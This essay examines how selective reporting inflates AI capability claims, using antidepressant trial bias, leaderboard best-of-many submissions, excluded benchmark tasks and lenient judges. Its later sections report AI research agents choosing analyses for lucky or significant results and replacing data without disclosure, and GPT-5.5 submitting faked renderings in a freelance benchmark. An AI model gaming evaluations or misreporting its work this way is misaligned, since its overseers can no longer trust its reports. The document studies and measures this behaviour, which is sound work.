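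Human help is the largest uncertainty in judging what Claude can do alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work out of an easier setting and into one where he thought two ideas could combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, describes months of extensive guidance and concludes that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. His description fits Alpöge's account, but his conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a success with a mathematician's help doesn't show what the model would have done without it.

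Alpöge's name is on at least five of the major AI-assisted results that Liu lists, including the Jacobian counterexample, the Riemann proof and a November proof about the Navier-Stokes equations without an external force. His guidance may make a large difference, or he may simply have early access to Anthropic's strongest models and plenty of computing power. Anthropic could find out by giving other mathematicians the same model, the same budget and a set of problems chosen in advance, and by running the model alone on those problems.

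## Antidepressant trials and the correction of publication bias

Outsiders can seldom find out how many failed attempts lie behind an announced proof. With antidepressants, researchers found the failed trials because drug companies had reported them to the FDA. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

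The FDA had reviewed 74 placebo-controlled trials of these drugs, involving 12,564 patients. It judged a trial positive if the drug clearly beat placebo on the main outcome the company had chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues searched for a journal article about each trial and asked the company when they couldn't find one.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Appeared as positive | Appeared as not positive | Never appeared |
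|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials (94%) reported as positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were positive. Eleven failed trials were published as successes because their articles highlighted some other, favorable result. Nine of those articles left out the disappointing main outcome.

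The journals also overstated the drugs' average benefit by about a third. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations of the patients' scores, and the average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's own figures for the published trials average 0.37, so the unpublished trials account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way companies and authors reported the published trials accounts for about 0.04.

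Selective publication had exaggerated the drugs' benefit, but all 12 still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled every trial of each drug. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They may have overcounted the missing trials slightly, because they ignored articles that covered several trials.

### Why the FDA had the failures

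A company that wants approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use as support. The protocol must state in advance how the company will collect and analyze the data, and the company must later submit the raw data and the results of that analysis. The FDA therefore knows that a trial exists, and what its main outcome measure is, before anyone knows the results.

Turner and colleagues needed both the list of trials and the protocols. The list showed which trials were never published, and the protocols showed which outcomes had been switched. Someone with only the 51 published articles might have found a 94% rate of positive results suspiciously high, but couldn't have calculated the FDA's figure of 51% from them. Readers of AI capability reports are usually in that position because no regulator holds a comparable list of tests, though public registration could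 create one.

The problem has shrunk in medicine. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as failures, six were never published, and two were published only in a combined article with a positive message. Companies openly reported 47% of the failures, up from about a tenth for the older drugs.

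The average benefit of the newer drugs was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files. Vilazodone, which accounted for five of the six missing trials, had the largest gap (0.28 against 0.16), while the two newest drugs had almost none. The overall gap disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. They think new disclosure rules played a major part in the improvement, but they can't separate the rules' effect from that of the lawsuits and bad publicity in the same years.

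### The selection ratio

The antidepressant figures can be turned into a general correction. Suppose a developer runs some tests that succeed and some that fail. It reports each success with probability a and each failure with probability b. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so:

reported odds = (a × successes) / (b × failures) = (a/b) × true odds

The selection ratio is a/b, or how many times likelier a success is to be reported than a failure. Rearranging gives:

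true odds = reported odds ÷ selection ratio

The odds of a positive result were 48 to 3, or 16, in the journals and 38 to 36, or about 1.06, in the FDA's files. Dividing the first by the second gives a selection ratio of about 15.

Missing trials explain only a small part of that number. Of the positive trials, 97% were published in some form, compared with 39% of the rest, a ratio of 2.5. If every published article had agreed with the FDA's assessment of its trial, 73% of the articles would have been positive. The 11 failures rewritten as successes multiplied the odds of a positive article by a further six. An AI lab might do the equivalent by missing its original target and then announcing success on another measure. Readers couldn't detect this from a complete list of the lab's tests unless the list also stated the original targets.

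The ratio of 15 is also imprecise, because it depends on only three trials published as failures. With two more, the ratio would have been about 9. For the newer antidepressants, where 17 of the 24 published trials were presented as positive, it was about 2.4. Ratios in other fields can be larger than either. In one set of studies linking a blood protein to heart disease, *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* estimated that favorable results were between 7 and 31 times as likely to be included as others.

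Suppose an AI laboratory reports that its model succeeded on nine of ten research projects, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the laboratory was as selective as the publishers of the newer antidepressant trials, the true odds are 9 ÷ 2.4 = 3.75, a success rate of 79%. With the older trials' ratio of 15, the true odds are 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6, a success rate of 37.5%.

Ten projects are also a small sample, and the correction increases the uncertainty. The 95% interval around nine successes out of ten runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Dividing the odds by 15 widens it to about 8% to 96%, so even a reader who knew the exact selection ratio would learn little about the success rate from this report.

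The formula fails if the laboratory reports ten successes and no failures, because the reported odds are infinite. A reader can still rule out very low rates if the ratio has a known limit. With a ratio of 15, a model with a true success rate below about 16% would produce ten reported successes in a row less than 5% of the time. But if a laboratory never reports failures, the ratio has no limit, and ten successes are compatible with almost any rate. The Erdős results had this problem until developers published their attempt counts.

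### Inferring the missing studies from the published ones

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so statisticians have developed ways to infer unpublished results from published ones. These methods are part of meta-analysis, which pools many studies of the same question.

The oldest common method is the funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true value, so a complete set should look like a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side looks thin. Trim-and-fill removes the small studies that make the funnel lopsided, re-estimates the center, then puts those studies back and adds an invented mirror-image study for each.

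PET-PEESE (precision-effect test and precision-effect estimate with standard error) uses the same pattern. It fits a line or curve through the results and extends it to estimate the result of a study with no sampling error.

Selection models focus on statistical significance instead. A result is conventionally significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. Larry Hedges, later with Jack Vevea, developed models that estimate how the chance of publication changes at such thresholds and give extra weight to underrepresented kinds of result. P-curve uses only the significant results. If an effect is real, very small p-values should outnumber those just under 0.05, whereas if there is no effect, significant p-values should be spread evenly.

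Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy (2019) estimate the chance of publication by comparing original studies with replications, or by looking at how results vary with precision across a large set of studies. They can then use the estimate to correct a single published result.

| Method | Main assumption | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel plot, trim-and-fill | Small studies with weak results go missing and large studies don't | Many studies of different sizes with similar true effects |
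| PET-PEESE | Small studies find bigger effects only because of selection | Many studies with a wide range of precision |
| Selection models | The chance of publication changes at known p-values, and true effects follow a bell curve | Many studies, including enough nonsignificant ones |
| P-curve | Every significant result is equally likely to appear | Several significant results with exact p-values |
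| Andrews and Kasy | The chance of publication depends on the strength of the result | Replications, or many studies whose true effects are unrelated to their precision |

The antidepressant trials are a useful test of funnel plots because the true extent of the bias is known. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* plotted the published trials for each of the 12 older drugs and found no visible asymmetry in any plot. The likely reason is that a trial's size had little to do with whether it was published. The median published trial had 153 patients, and the median unpublished trial had 146.

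Funnel plots can also suggest bias where there is little. Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022), in *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, cite a check on 28 sets of replications that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results, so there should have been little bias. A standard test for lopsided funnels flagged nine of the sets, and selection models flagged none. Selection models can also detect bias that funnel plots miss. In a set of studies on interactions between people of different races, the funnel looked fine, but a selection model estimated that nonsignificant results were only 19% as likely to appear as significant ones in the expected direction, a selection ratio of about 5.

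### Corrected estimates and large replications

Researchers can also test the corrections against large replications, in which many laboratories run the same study under a plan fixed in advance. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson did this in 2020 for 15 findings in psychology. Pooled estimates from the published studies were about three times as large as those from the replications and remained considerably larger after several kinds of correction. The researchers concluded that the corrections don't work well enough.

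Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They excluded every significant result in the expected direction and pooled the rest, which should correct for even extreme selection in favor of significance. For 13 findings where this was possible, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of them the new estimate was still larger than the replication's.

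Publication bias therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. Lewis and colleagues suggest that some effects really were smaller in the replications, because the original researchers had adapted their materials to the people they were studying. One original experiment asked non-Muslim British students to imagine meeting a British Muslim. Nearly all the replication sites kept "Muslim" as the outgroup, even though they were in nine countries with different attitudes. In other cases the two kinds of evidence agree. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* covers one such case, babies' preference for the way adults talk to babies.

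The same caution applies when an outside evaluator gets a lower score than an AI laboratory did. The laboratory may have hidden its bad runs, but it may also have used better prompts or tools. If better prompts or tools explain the gap, the laboratory's score is genuine but applies only to people who use the model in the same way.

### What strength of selection would erase the claim?

Most of these corrections don't work on a single capability report. A typical report gives one score per test, the tests use different scales, and many scores have no standard error. There are no small and large studies of the same question to form a funnel, and there may be no reported failures for a selection model to weight. Andrews and Kasy's method could help if outsiders reran a large sample of laboratories' claims. The outsiders could then estimate how selective laboratories usually are and apply that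 estimate to a new report, if the laboratory that wrote it was about as selective as the others.

Sensitivity analysis, which Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele adapted to publication bias in 2020, needs much less. It doesn't try to estimate how much selection took place. It calculates how much there would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and leaves the reader to judge whether that much is plausible. For a success rate, the calculation is one division:

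selection ratio needed = reported odds ÷ odds at the threshold

If the claim is that the model succeeds more than half the time, the threshold odds are 1. For the invented report of nine successes in ten, the results are:

| Claim about the true success rate | Selection ratio that erases it |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 2.25 |
| More than 50% | 9 |
| More than 25% | 27 |
| More than 10% | 81 |

Selection as mild as that for the newer antidepressants, at 2.4, would erase the first claim. The second claim would still hold at 2.4 but not at 15, the figure for the older drugs, and the third would hold at both. These figures do not include sampling error, which is large for ten projects.

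A similar method works for scores. Suppose a laboratory reports its new model's gains over the old one on six equally precise benchmarks. Four gains are clear (12, 9, 8 and 7 points) and two are too small to distinguish from noise (2 points and 1 point). The plain average is 6.5 points. If the laboratory was five times as likely to publish a clear gain as a weak one, each weak gain should count five times, and the average falls to 3.6 points. The worst-case estimate averages only the two weak gains, which gives 1.5 points.

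*Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) recommends this worst-case calculation partly because it works with few studies. The calculation needs at least one unimpressive result, so it can't be applied to a report that contains only successes. It also assumes that the published unimpressive results resemble the hidden ones, so a lab could defeat it by publishing its mildly disappointing results and hiding its worst ones.

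### Reporting the best of many tries

A laboratory can also inflate a result without hiding any failed test in the usual sense. It can make several versions of a model, run them all on the same benchmark and publish only the highest score. Suppose every version would get 80% of questions right in the long run, and the benchmark has 500 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the best score is on average too high by the following amounts:

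| Versions tried | Overstatement if errors are independent | If errors have a correlation of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The overstatement grows quickly at first and then slowly. It is smaller when the versions tend to get lucky on the same questions, because the best version then has less luck that the others don't share. Yang and Chen (2026) measured the 0.71 correlation in 12 families of related models on a public leaderboard, in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Private versions may be more similar to each other than those models are, or less similar.

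The figure of 27 comes from a 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had tested ten. The rules let developers withhold the scores of variants they didn't release.

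To show how this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but their results are inconsistent. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

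LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error and that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain fades as users cast new votes on the released model.

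Both sides had an interest, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the copies could easily be noise, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the best of several scores. The experiment's margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that level, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would reduce the noise and therefore the gain from picking the best score, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible for a well-tested model.

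*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, points out that if the variants differ in quality, testing many of them also helps the developer find a better one, which benefits users. Only the luck in the winning score should be discounted, and a fresh test removes it. Chatbot Arena collects fresh votes all the time, and if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 of them. A score in a launch post is not updated as those votes come in.

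Fresh tests don't solve every selection problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 90% in mathematics and 70% in coding, and another the reverse. A table that reports the better score in each subject shows 90% in both. Each score would hold up if somebody retested the version that earned it, but no user could get a model that good at both.

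Yang and Chen apply the logic of sensitivity analysis to leaderboards by calculating how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its lead over a rival stopped being convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 cases on an older leaderboard for open models where one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested hidden variants.

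One first-place model's lead could withstand 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not 27. With stricter allowances for selection, the limit fell to eight in one scenario. Another model's lead, on a later version of the leaderboard, survived 27 under every adjustment in the main analysis. Yang and Chen do not report how many variants these developers tried. Their method also doesn't cover developers that use each benchmark score to design the next variant, as they often do.

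### Evidence that laboratories don't favor flattering benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the main evidence against widespread strategic reporting. It compared nine benchmarks that laboratories publicize with ten others, all from 2024 or later, and found that models look only slightly better on the publicized ones. The difference was 0.12 units on its scale of capability. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so this equals about two and a half months of progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark anchored the scale.

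This is good evidence against a very large bias shared by most developers. It is weaker evidence against a moderate one, because 19 benchmarks can't measure the gap precisely. By a rough calculation from the average p-value of 0.22, the data would also be compatible with a true gap of 0.3 units, which is more than six months of progress.

The test could also miss several kinds of selection. It counted a benchmark as publicized if any of eight laboratories had ever reported a score on it, even for a laboratory that had left out its own embarrassing result. The analysis pooled models from many developers, so one unusually selective laboratory might not have changed the average much. It also excluded systems built for one benchmark, which makes sense for measuring general capability but removes some of the systems whose results were most likely to be selected.

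It also wasn't designed to check whether the scores in laboratories' own reports were too high. Some of its data came from Epoch AI's own runs, which don't repeat the luck in a laboratory's best attempt. A direct check would compare each laboratory's published score with an outsider's score for the same model on the same benchmark. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have obtained lower scores than developers on certain benchmarks, but a few cases don't establish how common or large the differences are.

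Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone study, and two of its five authors worked there. The study's code is public, so others can repeat the analysis with more benchmarks or separately for each lab.

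## Tasks left out of the count

A lab can pick its tasks fairly, run every one and still change the success rate by leaving some out of the calculation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, contains several such omissions. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty, measured by how long a person would need to do the task.

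The rates cover only tasks for which OpenAI could find out what happened. A session that ends in working code leaves a trace, but an abandoned one may not. If abandoned sessions are left out, the published rate is too high. Some successes also leave no trace, for example when an agent answers a question and the researcher moves on, and leaving them out makes the rate too low. For tasks that would take a person several hours, abandonment is probably the more common reason for a missing outcome, so the rates on those tasks are more likely too high than too low.

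OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. Leaving them out probably raises the rate too, because work is hardest to classify when nothing can check it automatically, and METR found that models do worse on such work.

The charts also omit any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This rule depends on group size, not success, and it stops a few heavy users from determining a result. But researchers rarely give agents kinds of tasks that agents can't yet do, so the missing points may be mostly early failures on long tasks, and omitting them would understate the improvement.

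Finally, a session counts as a success even if a researcher stepped in to help. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If agents succeeded in 60 of 100 such tasks (an invented figure), fewer than 30 of those successes were unaided. Some of the others might have succeeded without help, so the unaided success rate could be anywhere from that share to 60%. OpenAI presents the data as evidence that it has built an automated "research intern", which works under human direction. Counting assisted successes is reasonable for that claim, though it would be misleading for a claim about agents working alone.

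### Best and worst cases

If a laboratory discloses how many tasks it left out, readers can put bounds on the full rate, as with the untested bugs earlier, by assuming that the model would have failed or solved them all:

lowest rate = share counted × reported rate

highest rate = lowest rate + share left out

Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 sessions, could classify 700 and found that 70% of those succeeded. The success rate for all 1,000 would lie between 49%, if every unclassified session failed, and 79%, if every one succeeded. The gap between the bounds always equals the share left out, here 30 points. OpenAI's charts don't come with a count of the excluded sessions, so readers can't calculate bounds for the real data.

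OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had run only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It had run the same 477 for *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published four months earlier.

| Model | Reported, on 477 tasks | If it failed the other 23 | If it solved the other 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
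| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 would have outscored o3 on the full 500 tasks however the two had done on the 23 missing ones. Even if o3 had solved all 23 and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still have been ahead by about a point. But a rival that scored 74% on all 500 tasks could have been better or worse than GPT-5, depending on how many of the 23 GPT-5 would have solved.

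The worst case is unlikely. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the benchmark. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but models had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once in other people's runs. Restoring all 16 would raise GPT-5 mini's score only from 59.8% to 59.9%. If the 23 tasks OpenAI left out are similar, GPT-5's score on all 500 was close to 74.9%, and their omission matters less than sampling error, which is about 4 points either way.

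### Analyzing everyone assigned

Medicine has a standard rule against dropping inconvenient cases, called intention-to-treat analysis. *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* (McCoy, 2017) defines it as an analysis that includes every randomized patient and keeps each one in their assigned group, whatever treatment they received.

Suppose a pill does nothing, and in a trial comparing it with placebo, 10 of 100 patients die in each group. Twenty patients on the pill, including eight of the ten who die, stop taking it because they feel worse. If the investigators exclude those 20, the death rate on the pill falls to 2 in 80, or 2.5%, compared with 10% on placebo, so the pill appears to prevent three-quarters of deaths. Run-in periods avoid this problem because they remove patients before randomization.

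Real exclusions usually distort results less. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a check on 133 cancer trials, 69% of which had left some randomized patients out of their original analyses. When researchers restored about 1,800 patients, the results became less favorable to the experimental treatments, mostly by a small amount. The change could have mattered for chemotherapy in soft tissue sarcoma. Patients on chemotherapy died at 0.85 times the rate of the others when the excluded patients were left out, and at 0.90 times when they were included. Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009), in *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, concluded that such exclusions often bias results, but that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable.

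Investigators who can't find out what happened to a patient often assume the outcome least favorable to the new treatment, according to *Pre-referral rectal artesunate in severe malaria*, a critique of a malaria trial. The worst-case calculation for GPT-5 works the same way. The trial's investigators did the opposite and assumed that eight patients they had lost track of had all recovered.

The equivalent rule for AI keeps every task given to a model in the denominator, including those where it crashed, refused or ran out of time. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, gets 15 wrong and runs out of time on 25. Its success rate is 60%, but a lab that drops the 25 as "incomplete runs" would report 80% (60 of 75).

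A label doesn't guarantee that the rule was followed. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* reviewed trials published in four leading journals in 2008. In 22% of the analyses described as intention-to-treat, the investigators had excluded patients who didn't follow the treatment protocol. Readers should be just as cautious about "We ran the full benchmark" if the lab doesn't give the number of tasks.

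### Developers who held tasks back

Omissions can also make AI look less useful than it is. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each whether they could use AI. Developers allowed to use AI could choose not to, and METR analyzed each task by whether AI was allowed, much as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

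Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the study is now of interest mainly for its method.

Developers had to list their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. This stopped them from splitting up or redefining the work once they knew, but they still chose which tasks to list. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he left off tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

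Withheld tasks had become a serious problem by the next trial. METR (2026) reported on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who had worked on more than 800 tasks since August 2025. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

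One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A few such tasks could greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial's measured saving is 4%. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 49%.

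That example probably exaggerates the benefit. The first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, and a developer might never have started the 20-hour task without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and arrived at a speedup of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large speedup and did not offer the figure as a best guess.

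Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks make unaided work look faster than it was, which also hides some of AI's benefit. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit for these developers, and only very weak evidence of its size. It has considered paying more, running shorter experiments or setting the tasks itself, which it later did in the pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with an older model. Setting the tasks prevents developers from withholding work, but METR then has to choose tasks that resemble their usual work.

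### When research agents choose the evidence

As labs hand research to agents, selection can happen without any employee deciding to leave something out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that plan experiments, run them and write papers. They invented a task about sequences of colored shapes so that it couldn't have been in the systems' training data.

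In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmarks to test its method on. The researchers gave the benchmarks random names to hide their five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 saw only the names, 18% of its choices came from the easiest level, close to the 20% expected by chance. When it also saw the best previous score on each benchmark, the share rose to 47%. It may have preferred benchmarks with impressive scores, but a reader of its papers would still see results mostly from easy tests. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty.

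The researchers also tested how the systems decide which experiment to develop or report. They took sets of five candidates and swapped the scores on the test data, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Test data should be used only for a final check, so the swap should have made no difference. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore partly selecting for lucky test scores, which inflates the result in the same way as publishing the best of many model versions.

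Other shortcuts made the results more obviously wrong. Luo and colleagues had corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels in some test sets, so a valid method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported 97% or more after replacing the data with a smaller sample or its own data, and its papers didn't always disclose this. The researchers found no sign that either system trained on test data or deliberately reported only flattering metrics.

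These systems are old by current standards, but newer agents can be just as selective if the instructions encourage it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. An analysis fixed in advance would produce a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported one at rates ranging from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

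Unlike a human researcher, an agent can be reset and run again, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the result. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then take the rate at which it chooses that analysis when the result looks favorable and divide it by the overall rate. A ratio of 1 means the results didn't influence the choice. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, the ratio for GPT-6-Luna was 2.42. The correction would raise a reported p-value of 0.03 to about 0.07, which is no longer significant by the usual standard. In simulations, it brought the rate of false findings back to near 5%.

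Agents don't always favor exciting results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the full records of two agent-run projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of 11 people asked had expected cherry-picking, but the agents dropped their initial marketable claims in favor of negative results. Two projects are too few to show how often this happens. The instructions also differed, since nobody had asked these agents for a single compelling finding.

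Outsiders can rarely detect this kind of selection from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a mix of sound and faulty projects, including some with faults they had planted. When it saw only the papers, it classified 51% correctly, about as well as guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

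Some tasks should be left out of the count. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task can be passed only by a solution containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the instructions. A model that fixes the problem correctly but gives the function another name fails. Leaked answers cause the opposite error, because a model that has seen a solution in training can pass without being able to solve the problem.

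SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind GPT-5's 74.9%, has both flawed tasks and tasks that models have partly memorized. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

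Dropping the 82 flawed tasks and recalculating can overstate a model's score, because OpenAI looked for flaws only where a model had failed. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82. Without the flawed tasks, its score rises from 80% to 91% (380 of 418). But nobody checked the 362 tasks outside OpenAI's review for tests that are too lenient. If 30 of the model's passes there were wrong solutions, its true rate on the 418 tasks is 84%. Auditing a random sample of passes would show how common wrong solutions are among them.

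OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests let incomplete solutions through. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. Since only about 70% are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The model's success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

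The timing of an exclusion is good evidence of whether it is fair. *Intention to treat*, a 1993 discussion of the medical rule, reports that most authors allow investigators to remove ineligible patients if they recorded the relevant criteria before randomization and, preferably, announced the plan in the protocol. OpenAI's 23 omitted tasks pass a similar test. OpenAI named them all, and the list was the same for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 as for GPT-5 in August, so it can't have chosen them because GPT-5 failed them.

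Whoever decides which tasks are broken should also do so without seeing how the models did. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro came close to this, judging each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the models' attempts. However, they reviewed only 286 tasks, and the automated filter that picked those had access to the attempts. The same tasks should be excluded for every model in a comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran 477 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI runs 484.

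A laboratory can settle most of these doubts by publishing its score both with and without the excluded tasks. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI reported 54.6% without the 23 excluded tasks and 52.1% with them counted as failures. For GPT-5, it reported only the higher score, but it disclosed how many tasks it had omitted, so readers could calculate the lower one.

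## The choice of judge

After a lab has chosen the tasks, its results can still depend on who judges the outputs. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as 3D models, animations and data analyses. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In July 2026, they accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's work. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge that it had calibrated on older models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, that judge overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold, although it ranked the models in roughly the right order.

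Grading this work is hard because the judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them as a paying client would. In one 3D modeling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, and only a judge who opened the model and examined its geometry could have noticed. The agents' software in that round included a critic, a second agent that inspected the work and sent it back for changes. If an automated judge misses the same kinds of faults as the critic, it will tend to miss the faults that remain after the critic's review.

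Even a somewhat lenient judge can inflate the result this much when most of the work is bad. Suppose a judge accepts every good project and one in eight bad ones. If 6.3% of the projects are good, the measured success rate will be 6.3% + 0.125 × 93.7% = 18%, nearly three times the true rate. If 60% are good, it will be 65%. Readers should therefore be most suspicious of an automated judge on tasks that models usually fail.

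### Noise, favoritism and hindsight

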